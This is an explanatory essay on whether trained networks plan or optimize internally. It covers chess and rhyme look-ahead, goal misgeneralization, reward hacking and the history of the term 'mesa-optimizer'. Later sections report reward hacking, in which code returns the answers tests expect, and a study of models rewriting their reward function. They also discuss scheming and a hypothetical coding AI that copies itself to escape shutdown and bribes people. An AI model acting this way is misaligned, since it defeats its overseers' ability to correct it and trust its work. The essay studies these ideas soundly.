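Strong chess programs usually combine a neural network with a search routine that programmers wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the move-suggesting network of one such program, Leela Chess Zero, without the search routine. The network processes a position in one pass through its 15 layers and gives a probability for each legal move.

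To find positions where rules of thumb tend to fail, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. Their probe could read the rook's move from the network's activations before the knight had moved. Across the puzzles, the probe predicted the destination square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

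The researchers then tested whether Leela's network, which keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, used this information. They changed one detail of a position so that Leela no longer rated the winning move highly, although the weaker network's output hardly changed. They ran Leela's network on the changed position and copied its numbers for a single square into a run on the original position. Copying the numbers for the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect, on average enough to lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the next most influential square had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

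Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information back from the square of the later move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single attention weight in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect at least as large as lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18%.

These results establish look-ahead along one line of play, in puzzles selected to require it. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines. Researchers can't give this network more time on a position, as they did in Sokoban, because it processes each position in a single pass. The closest equivalent is the rise in the probe's accuracy, which mostly continues from layer to layer until the twelfth.

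*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later extended this result. It reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one sequence of moves, though how it does so varies greatly with the position. Processing several lines is closer to search than following one, but a network can represent several lines without scoring them all by the same criterion.

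*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' analysis on what it calls "forgotten puzzles" to find out whether look-ahead had failed on them or had worked normally and been overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors, which are something like habitual preferences for certain kinds of move, override look-ahead. If this is right, a network can look ahead and still choose its move for another reason, which counts against assuming that a network's behaviour serves the objective of whatever search it contains.

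Playing strength alone is weak evidence about whether a network looks ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million weights on 15.3 billion chess-move evaluations from Stockfish, a program that searches. The trained network does no explicit search, yet it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles.

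Even this setup compares candidate moves. A short program outside the network runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted value. The setup has no built-in routine for exploring the replies to those moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network might have learned to do some of this internally, because it resembles Leela's network in design and strength. It might also rely on very good judgements of how positions look. The 2025 follow-ups examined Leela's network, so they don't show which is true of this one.

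*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that its network found a famous king walk once played by Nigel Short, and presents this as long-term planning. But a network that was good at recognising safe squares for a king might find the same walk one move at a time.

Whatever these networks do in a single pass, adding explicit search makes play much stronger. In a tournament Ruoss and colleagues held between programs, Leela's move-suggesting network scored 2292 on its own, while the full program, with 400 simulations per move, scored 2858.

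### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and rhyming verse is a convenient test of whether they plan ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a model has to end the next line with a rhyme such as "rabbit". It could look for a rhyme only when it gets to the last word, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads there.

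*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment from earlier that year in which Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, planned ahead for two possible line endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Having two candidate endings active does not amount to comparing two finished lines. Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt studied, whereas their own analysis of weights applies to every Sokoban level.

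Work on other models has produced mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) examines 23 openly available models, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, and reports evidence of planning across them. It looks for two signs of planning. At the end of the first line, the model should already represent the family of rhymes it needs, in a way that affects the word it eventually writes. The words in the middle of the second line should then make that rhyme more likely.

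*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found less planning in the Qwen-3 family of models. For each model, the researchers took up to 100 couplets that it had completed with a rhyme and traced which internal features led to the rhyming word. The larger models had an interpretable mechanism for rhyming, but they did little planning at the start of the second line. In one example, features that signal the approaching end of a line of verse became active about halfway through the line and eventually led to the rhyme.

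The two findings may be compatible. A model that has just written "fright" could represent the sound "-ight" throughout the next line without selecting "night" or "light" until late in the line. Researchers would then find planning early if they count the sound as a plan, but later or not at all if they require a particular word.

Decoding a rhyme early also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore calls a position in the text compatible with planning if researchers can predict the coming rhyme from the model's activations there much better than elsewhere. It calls the position a causally active planning site only if copying in activations from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the model towards that other rhyme.

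Even the positive results on rhyme are about a single word a short distance ahead. They are evidence that language models can prepare for what they will write, but only weak evidence that a model generates alternatives and ranks them. They provide no evidence yet on whether a model has an objective that lasts beyond the poem.

### Optimization without a goal in the world

Some researchers have used "mesa-optimization" to mean a learning procedure that a network runs while processing its input, which is quite different from planning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) argues that this is how a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can pick up a pattern from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

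Suppose the input gives two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and then asks for y when x = 3. One way to answer is to assume that y = wx and find the w that makes the squared error on the examples as small as possible:

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

Gradient descent can start from w = 0 and repeatedly subtract 0.1 times the slope of L. The slope at w = 0 is −10, so the first step gives w = 1 and a prediction of 3. The next two steps give w = 1.5 and w = 1.75, with predictions of 4.5 and 5.25. Each step halves the remaining error, so the predictions approach 6. Unlike the network's weights, w exists only while the network processes this input, and another set of examples would lead to another w.

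A transformer is well suited to this calculation. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of η, one step of gradient descent on examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ. The prediction for a new x is then

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

Suppose a prompt contains example inputs with their answers, followed by a new input. If a linear model starts with zero weights and takes one step of gradient descent on the examples, its prediction for the new input is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by the product of its own input and the new one. Attention layers also compute weighted sums of earlier items, and a single layer of a simplified kind can compute this one exactly. A stack of layers can therefore carry out several steps of gradient descent. "Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" (2022) reports evidence that trained networks do this.

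In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues extend the idea to networks that predict the next item in a sequence. They hypothesise that such a network builds a temporary model of the sequence and improves it by gradient steps as new items arrive. They call this mesa-optimization because ordinary training produces the inner procedure.

One objection is that a step of gradient descent can be described more plainly as averaging the earlier answers, with more weight on similar inputs, at least when there is only one step and it starts from zero. Describing the calculation as optimization is more informative when a network takes several steps and its error shrinks with each one. Jenner and colleagues have a different concern, that this line of research uses simple tasks and networks trained for the purpose, where one simple algorithm is enough.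 It doesn't follow that a language model handles an ordinary conversation in the same way.

If the account is right, though, the network is an optimizer in a fairly literal sense. It has an objective, L, and moves through a series of candidate values of w towards a lower L. It has no future actions to represent, because it only makes a prediction.

The objective ranks only values of w. If the examples were noisy, the network couldn't lower its error by getting someone to supply cleaner ones, because its procedure can change only w. The objective also doesn't depend on what anyone does with the prediction. Skalse's linear program solver is the same kind of optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues make this objection briefly in their 2025 paper. They accept that fitting a regression may count as mesa-optimizing a loss but say that it isn't agentic behaviour. They offer their Sokoban network as an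 example of agentic behaviour.

A transformer that fits a line therefore supports only one part of the 2019 argument, that training can produce optimization nobody programmed. To pursue something in the world, a network would also have to search over its own actions and score them by their consequences.

### Search written out in text

Reasoning models come closer to this in some respects. Developers train these language models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the steps often include options that the model then rejects. Bush and colleagues compare the way their Sokoban agent revised its routes with the way DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, sometimes corrects mistakes in its own written reasoning.

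Suppose someone asks a language model that reasons step by step for the cheapest way home. It writes that the train costs £12, the bus £9 and a taxi £30, and recommends the bus. The text lists three candidates and compares them by price, so readers can see much of the evidence that researchers had to extract from the Sokoban network. Researchers can also let the model write more and test whether its answers improve. Taufeeque and colleagues noted in 2024 that step-by-step reasoning does improve language models' results on many tasks.

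It takes an experiment to show whether the comparison determines the answer, because the model might have been going to recommend the bus anyway and have written the prices as a justification. Researchers could change the written prices so that the train costs £9 and the bus £12, then let the model continue. If it now recommends the train, the written comparison affects the recommendation. If it still recommends the bus, something else determined the choice. This is the same kind of test as editing a planned route in Sokoban, except that researchers change written words instead of numbers inside the network.

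It is less clear which system is doing the searching when a language model compares fares by writing them out. The network makes one pass over the text so far to produce each token, and no single pass has to compare all the fares. The network can write down the train's price and the bus's price in earlier passes, then pick the lower one in a later pass. The search then belongs to the network and its text together, much as a person might need pencil and paper to do long division.

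A model can also use tools to search. If it calls a route planner to find the cheapest journey, it relies on a search that programmers wrote, as the full version of Leela does. It could instead write and run its own short search program. The network would then supply both the search and its criterion, but the search would run on an ordinary processor, and examining the network's weights wouldn't reveal it as a stored procedure.

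Hubinger and colleagues treat the network itself as the mesa-optimizer. Their definition may exclude a reasoning model that compares options only in writing, if we apply it to a single forward pass. That seems too narrow for predicting what the model will do, since people use the network together with the text it writes. If we treat the network and its text as one system, the search happens inside that system, and the model in the fare example counts as an optimizer.

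It is harder to call the model a mesa-optimizer. As described in 2019, a mesa-optimizer gets both its search and its objective from training. Here training may have taught the model how to search, but the user supplied the criterion "cheapest", and the next user may ask for the quickest way home. The model then has no fixed mesa-objective to compare with the base objective. Developers would need to know whether it reliably adopts the criterion in its instructions and whether it adds any of its own.

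The model could add a criterion without writing it down. In the example, it never mentioned walking, which is free. Perhaps it judged the distance too great, or perhaps training had made it less likely to propose options that users dislike. Either way, part of the selection took place inside the network before the written comparison began. A model can also apply a written criterion in an unexpected way. If the red-door agent were a language model that wrote "go to the door" but described red keys as doors, it would state the intended goal while making choices that served a different one.

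Written reasoning lets people inspect some of a model's search, but it doesn't show what happens in the forward passes that produce the text. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) call it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal, although such agents appear to reason. The answer matters for deceptive alignment, which requires a system to compare misbehaving now with waiting. If a model could make that comparison only in writing, its developers might read it, but the comparison would not appear in the text if the model made it within a single forward pass, as Leela's network does when it looks ahead in a difficult puzzle.

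## The terms that replaced mesa-optimizer after 2021

Finding out whether a network searches can take years, as it did with the Sokoban network. Observing an agent competently pursue the wrong thing in a new situation is much easier, and from 2021 researchers began to give that behaviour its own names. Some of these terms make no claim about search or stored objectives, while others still make part of that claim.

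### Two approaches to one problem

In 2021 a group of researchers trained several agents that kept their skills in new situations but used them to pursue the wrong objective. The group called this an objective robustness failure, using a term Hubinger had introduced the year before. They avoided the phrase "inner misalignment" because many people associated it with mesa-optimizers, and they didn't want to imply that they had found one.

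jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, announced the results on LessWrong on 23 June. (jbkjr is the username of Jack Koch, one of the researchers.) Their choice of words didn't fully catch on even there, since one of the comments praised the work and hoped for more experiments on "inner alignment".

The group also described two approaches to the underlying problem. The objective-focused approach, from Hubinger and colleagues, concerns what objective a network has. It requires developers to find an objective that would produce good behaviour in every situation if a network optimized it perfectly, and then to get the network to pursue it.

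The generalization-focused approach, which Rohin Shah prefers, focuses on how a network will behave in situations unlike its training. It requires developers to get good behaviour on the training distribution, and then make sure the network never does anything catastrophic outside it. On this approach, talking about a network's goals is worthwhile only if it helps to predict what the network will do.

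The engineers who trained the red-door agent might wonder whether a reward for reaching doors is also the right reward in mazes with blue doors. This is a sensible question under the objective-focused approach. It hardly matters under the generalization-focused approach, because the reward code never ran in those mazes and so had no effect on the weights. The engineers should instead ask what the agent will do there and whether any of it would be unacceptable.

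The objective-focused approach faces the familiar problem of inferring goals from behaviour. Shah's method implies that no agent can be bad at pursuing its own objective. To avoid that conclusion, we have to decide which actions are mistakes and which reflect unusual preferences.

The generalization-focused approach doesn't draw a sharp line between lost skills and a wrong goal either, and the group accepted that failures lie on a spectrum. A critic raised a different problem, imagining a network that hacks the computer it is being trained on and starts doing damage over the internet. The damage happens during training, so it isn't a failure to generalize to later situations, but blaming the training objective seems odd too.

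### The coin experiment

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reports the group's best-known result, in which agents learned to run to the far right of a level whether or not the coin was there. The group trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels of the video game CoinRun, then tested it on new levels with the coin in random places. The agent still handled the game's enemies and obstacles well.

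They counted it as a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and as a failure of objective if it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. The higher the percentage, the less often the agents ignored the coin in the test. By one reader's estimate from the published chart, 2% cut failures of objective to about a third.

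Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. They also made the coin invisible, and agents that had always trained with the coin at the end of the level earned almost the same reward as before, so these agents probably got the coin only by happening to run into it. Agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

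In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues looked more closely at what the agent was pursuing. Their training method gives the network two outputs, an actor that picks the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimate to improve the actor. On 950 images from the game, this estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference.

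The researchers then changed the game so that the agent could walk through the wall at the end. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had been aiming for the same place, the agent would have stopped there or come back. It kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases.

"Reach the end of the level" is therefore a convenient description of the agent's goal, but the actor seems to follow something more like "move right". Someone who had inspected the critic to find the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. The result also doesn't suggest that the agent was searching, since moving right while avoiding obstacles could be a fairly simple rule.

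Another experiment used a version of Barnett's maze game with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

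This agent also opened chests, and Koch and colleagues described its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The description fits what they saw, but it is too vague for us to always predict where the agent will go next.

### A change of name

Langosco and co-author Lee Sharkey presented the work in 2021 at ICML, a machine learning conference, where it was listed as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The full paper appeared at the same conference in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

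Shah had proposed the term "goal misgeneralization". Koch and colleagues adopted it to avoid having two names for one phenomenon, and to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, in which the reward fails to capture what the designers want. In a footnote, they say they avoid the language of mesa-optimization partly to "not depend on a notion of optimization". They also grant there that, on a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization might be the same thing as misaligned mesa-optimization.

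The definition changed along with the name. In 2021 the researchers used the intentional stance to decide whether an agent has a behavioral objective, but in the later version they used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. Under the later definition, an agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent gets a low reward in a new situation while its behavior fits a goal better than it fits a simple rule mapping inputs to outputs.

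They tested this on four kinds of path through a 20-by-20 grid. As before, a lower score means a hypothesis predicted the path better.

| Path | Agent score | Device score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 7% |
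| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The test correctly separates the path with the wrong goal from the one with lost skills. But the researchers generated these paths from rules they wrote themselves, so the results show that the definition works in clear cases, not that the coin agent satisfies it. They also acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments and that deciding which goals to include is hard.

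Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization, the type in which the network searches using an explicit objective, but Koch and colleagues say that either can occur without the other. A mesa-optimizer might have exactly the right objective and pursue it by unacceptable means, for example by making self-fulfilling predictions. Koch and colleagues' view is closer to the 2019 definition, which allows a mesa-optimizer's objective to match the base objective everywhere.

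### A wrong goal without a stored goal

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any system that learns, including systems that don't use reinforcement learning. In the new situation, three things must be true:

- The system is capable of what its designers intended.
- Its behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

The paper provisionally defines a system as capable of a task if a little extra training or a suitable prompt would quickly get it to do the task well. Behaviour fits a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. The system doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to achieve it.

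Suppose the red-door agent walks past blue doors to red keys. If a few blue-door mazes would quickly teach it to go to doors of any colour, its goal has misgeneralized. If it can't see blue and would have to learn to find blue doors from scratch, this is a capability failure.

Their clearest example is an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world. The right order changes between episodes. The agent gains reward for a correct visit and loses reward for a wrong one, and it can observe its rewards. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, so it learned to follow the partner.

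The researchers then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the partner and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, although it could observe the penalties. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Only the first failure counts as goal misgeneralization, because the agent was still using its skills there.

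Sometimes an agent creates the new situation itself. In one grid game, agents earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught them, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training. When Shah and colleagues let them play for 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes didn't have this problem.

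A language model can also fail in this way without reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of sums that each required asking for the values of two unknowns first. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?", as though it had to ask at least one question before answering.

The definition covers systems that work very differently inside. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant that books flights for Alice learns her preferences from her past choices. Her score for a flight goes down by its cost, by 5 points for each stop and by 3 points if it is at night. The assistant happens to learn a formula that adds the cost, subtracts 5 points for each stop and adds 2 points for a night flight.

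| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night? | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |

Both formulas put flight A first, so the assistant seems to have understood her. But given a non-stop day flight costing 4 and a non-stop night flight costing 8, it scores them 4 and 10 and books the night flight. Alice would score them −4 and −11.

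This assistant compares options by a criterion it has learned. At the other extreme, Shah and colleagues include an image classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Saying that its goal is to detect rulers adds little to saying that it relies on the wrong feature. The term has become much easier to apply than "mesa-optimizer", so we learn less about a system when someone applies it.

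It can also be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from bad feedback. InstructGPT, a language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned from harmless questions that it should always be informative. But the people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved of the advice and rewarded the wrong behaviour.

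Researchers deliberately produced most of these examples, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the examples provide little evidence of how common the problem is. The argument that such failures could lead to catastrophe also reintroduces the assumption that the system can plan. In one hypothetical story, an AI that writes code has learned to pursue clicks on the button that accepts its code. It realises that its developers would shut it down for misbehaving, so it secretly copies itself to other computers and steals money to bribe people to click. The story depends on this ability to plan, which the term "goal misgeneralization" doesn't imply.

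### Goals inside the network again

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explicitly say that a policy plans towards internally-represented goals if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain favoured outcomes, which are its goals.

The simplest example Ngo and colleagues give is PlaNet, an agent with three learned models. One estimates the current state of the world, one predicts how an action will change it, and one predicts reward. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the predicted rewards. If its reward model has learned to recognise some outcome reliably, that outcome counts as a goal. Engineers built this planning procedure into PlaNet, but Ngo and colleagues think a single network could learn to do something similar in its weights and activations.

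PlaNet also shows why it can help to know how an agent works internally. Suppose the red-door agent worked the same way and its reward model predicted high reward for red objects. More practice at predicting the effects of its moves would help it avoid dead ends, but also help it reach the red keys faster. Fixing failures of capability can therefore make a wrong goal more harmful.

This definition is looser than the 2019 one, since the goal may be implicit and a network can have several conflicting goals, some of them good. The network still has to predict outcomes and choose on that basis, so a rule like "move right" doesn't qualify. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far existing networks do this. They expect it to become much more common, because planning makes good use of limited data and developers will want systems that can handle long tasks.

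"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" warns particularly about broadly-scoped goals, which apply over long periods or in unprecedented situations. InstructGPT, for example, was trained mostly on English instructions but also followed instructions in French, which suggests that it learned something more general than its training required. An unwanted goal could generalize in the same way. The example is only suggestive, because a model can generalize across languages without predicting outcomes or choosing between them.

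A later revision of the paper cites von Oswald and colleagues' work on in-context gradient descent as a discovery of internally represented objectives. That seems to stretch the paper's own definition, because a network that fits a line to examples isn't choosing actions by predicting their outcomes.

### Would an agent want its reward?

All these terms leave open which goal an agent is likely to learn. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against expecting that goal to be reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Such an agent doesn't need to run a search or represent reward explicitly, so "optimizer" here describes only what the agent chooses.

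Turner imagines a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin. Each time it does, a person presses a button, and the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner thinks it would have no particular reason to press the button, because its training has strengthened computations about rubbish. If it cared about putting rubbish away, it would even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it might make the robot care about buttons.

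One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward, such as redness in the red-door mazes.

Selection alone doesn't rule out an agent that wants reward for its own sake, because such an agent could do just as well in training as one that wants to reach the target. Turner accepts that some agents could value reward. He argues that reward won't be their main goal, partly because he expects agents to learn about rubbish long before they have any idea of reward.

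Language models are different because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since said that he overlooked this in 2022. He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did then, but he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

By 2025, researchers often used "reward hacking" for some of the bad behaviour of language models, such as writing code that returns the exact answers the tests expect instead of solving the problem. The term has added to the confusion, because some people took this behaviour as proof that models do want reward. Turner answers that finding an unintended way to pass a test is different from wanting the reward signal for its own sake. In an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in well under 1% of trials.

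A model that cheats to pass tests could be trying to get reward, pass the tests or satisfy the user, or it could be following a habit that training has strengthened. The term "reward hacking" is useful partly because it lets people report the behaviour without deciding which explanation is right. To test for Turner's reward optimizer, researchers would have to separate the reward from the task and see which one the model chose across many different situations.

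### Good behaviour as a strategy

Describing a model as "scheming" is a stronger claim. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a long report on scheming in 2023, and the word has come to mean behaving well in training or testing as a means to a hidden goal. It overlaps heavily with deceptive alignment, which Ngo and colleagues define as behaving in ways that earn high reward mainly for instrumental reasons. As defined in 2019, deceptive alignment applied only to mesa-optimizers.

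The newer definitions of scheming require an agent to have a goal and to behave well because of what it expects to gain later, but they don't require a stored objective of any particular form. This makes scheming quite different from goal misgeneralization. The coin agent ran to the end of the level in training because it had learned to go there, not because it expected a later chance to ignore the coin.

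A schemer also has to recognise when it is safe to stop behaving well. Ngo and colleagues tested some of the knowledge this would take. A version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of their questions on topics such as its own architecture and training. It also judged correctly, for every news article they asked about, whether the article could have been in its training data. Even without explicit dates, the model could use clues such as a person having changed jobs.

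A model that can tell an article is recent can't necessarily tell whether it is being tested, and neither ability is evidence of a hidden goal. The same knowledge would help an honest model answer questions about itself.

### The red-door agent under each term

Suppose again that the red-door agent goes to a red key in a maze with a blue door. Researchers would need different evidence to apply each term to it:

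| Term | What they would have to establish | Claim about its inner workings |
|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimizer | Training produced a search that scores its options by a stored criterion | Search and an explicit objective |
| Goal misgeneralization | It reaches red objects skilfully and could easily learn to reach blue doors | None |
| Internally-represented goal | It chooses moves by predicting whether they will lead to red objects | Prediction and favoured outcomes |
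| Reward optimizer | It would give up reaching a door to get reward | None |
| Scheming | It went to doors in training so that it could pursue red objects later | A hidden goal and reasoning about the future |

A single walk to the red key isn't enough evidence to apply any of these terms. Repeated tests in varied mazes could establish goal misgeneralization, but they would give no reason to suspect scheming, because an agent that had only ever pursued redness would have behaved the same way in the red-door mazes.

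### Has the old term disappeared?

No published count seems to exist of how often papers use each of these terms each year, so it is hard to say how much usage has changed. The coin paper is clear evidence that some researchers deliberately moved away from the language of mesa-optimization. But they did so to describe failures in which they had no evidence of search, and the older term had never strictly applied to those failures.

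People have continued to use "mesa-optimizer" when they are writing about search. In 2021 Hubinger still defended a definition based on mechanism, and in 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues presented their Sokoban network as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. By then, von Oswald and colleagues had used "mesa-optimization" for a network that fits a model to its input. Simply counting how often the word appears would not distinguish these uses.

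"Inner alignment" is also still in use, but people now mean different things by it. Hubinger and colleagues, who defined it in 2019, applied it only to mesa-optimizers. Shah and colleagues use "inner misalignment" for any mismatch between the objective that designers train on and the one that best describes the system's behaviour. Ngo and colleagues use "inner alignment" for the problem of getting a policy to learn desirable internally-represented goals. The coin agent is therefore misaligned in Shah and colleagues' sense. It is not misaligned in the 2019 sense unless it turns out to contain a search, and in Ngo and colleagues' sense the answer depends on whether the agent predicts where its moves will lead.

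## Do the words mislead the people who use them?

AI researchers worried about their vocabulary long before the term "mesa-optimizer" existed. In the 1970s, programmers often named parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL, for example. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that such names mislead many people, above all the person who chose them.

### Calling the main loop G0034

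Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, called these names "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what the programmer hopes the code will do. He did not object to naming ordinary code after its purpose. Someone who calls a routine SORT already knows several ways to sort a list, so the name just records what the routine does. But nobody knew how to write a program that understands, so a programmer who called the main loop UNDERSTAND was assuming what the program was supposed to demonstrate.

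McDermott advised giving the loop a meaningless name, G0034, and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Alternatively, the programmer could name the loop after what it does. If the theory is that understanding consists of finding intersections in a network of nodes, the loop could be called NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, and readers could judge the theory for themselves.

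One name he criticised was "General Problem Solver", given to an early program known by 1976 mainly for solving puzzles. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes his suggestion that the program should have been called "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". He also criticised Conniver, a programming language he had helped to create, for calling its multiple databases "contexts". The word made it sound easy to write a program that understands a sentence in context.

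*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) makes the same complaint about the names of tests. Researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it measures, such as reading or question answering. When a program beats the human score on a reading benchmark, newspapers report that computers read better than people, although the program may have little of the general ability the name suggests.

Trained networks make McDermott's advice harder to follow. His programmers could read the loop. Anyone who reads the rest of the badly written maze program that Filan described to Hubinger can see that "my_utility" holds the length of a path. But nobody wrote the parts of a trained network, and researchers took years to work out what the Sokoban network does. People therefore tend to apply words like "optimizer" to the whole network before anyone has found a part that those words could describe.

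### Turner's list of suspect words

Alex Turner quoted McDermott at length in a 2024 essay, *Dreams of AI alignment*, and argued that people who work on AI risk had fallen into the same habit. Turner's list of suspect terms includes "utility", "optimal", "mesa objective" and "optimization pressure", as well as common words such as "reward", "agent" and "training".

"Optimal" normally means that no alternative is better. Turner offers two replacements with different meanings. The first is "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations", which means roughly that further training of the same kind no longer changes the policy. A red-door agent could reach that point while still taking eight steps to a door it could reach in five. The second is, roughly, the sequence of actions with the highest expected utility given the beliefs we attribute to some particular agent. This wording forces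 speakers to say whose beliefs they mean.

For "utility", he suggests a long phrase that begins "internal unit of decision-making incentivization" and ties this unit to the system's representations of future events. The phrase describes something inside a network, so it would be wrong in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, where utilities only summarize an agent's choices. But having to choose between the two meanings would at least make people notice the difference.

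Turner gives no replacement for "mesa objective". Following McDermott, one could try "the number by which this network ranks its candidate routes". That phrase is awkward for a network in which nobody has found any candidate routes. McDermott wanted plain names to expose this kind of gap.

He gives none for "optimization pressure" either, but a commenter suggested avoiding the word "optimize" and instead describing the feedback loop's steps, where it runs, and what else it changes. The red-door agent's loop is a run through a maze, a reward, and a small change to the weights. It runs only in mazes with red doors. It makes the agent more likely to reach those doors and also strengthens any response to redness that helped. Someone who reads that description is unlikely to think that more pressure would make the agent care about doors.

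Another of Turner's examples is "discount rate", the number γ that makes later rewards count for less in training. He objects that the name encourages people to assume that a trained network grades its own plans with the same γ. The network may have learned to take short routes without grading plans at all.

Turner accepts that people need many of these words to communicate. He recommends replacing them at least in private thought, and says that with practice a long phrase becomes a single idea.

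### Do arguments about risk depend on wordplay?

Most of Turner's essay is about whether words have misleading associations. Near the end, Turner makes a much stronger claim, that "subtle word games" account for a large part of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophic accident. But an argument can contain misleading words and still be sound if it gives reasons for each step.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in the discussion under *Dreams of AI alignment*. He agreed that the terms are suggestive and that this is bad, and thought most of the relevant people agreed. He also thought many particular arguments for accident risk were poor, but he blamed careless reasoning and bad empirical predictions more than vocabulary. Turner replied that he believed the stronger claim but hadn't meant the essay to support it. A later version of the essay keeps the list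 of words but omits the claim.

Turner and Greenblatt discussed one actual case, an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that an AI system trained by reinforcement learning could eventually seize power. Turner thought Cotra relied heavily on the word "reward" when predicting what the system would want in the long run. Without the word, he said, there was less justification for singling out particular long-term goals. Greenblatt thought Cotra had been careful, because she considered several things that go along with reward in training and that a system might come to pursue. He said the argument would be just as good with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" in place of "reward".

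They didn't settle it, but Greenblatt suggested a good test. If an argument depends on a word's associations, it should get weaker when someone rewrites it without the word.

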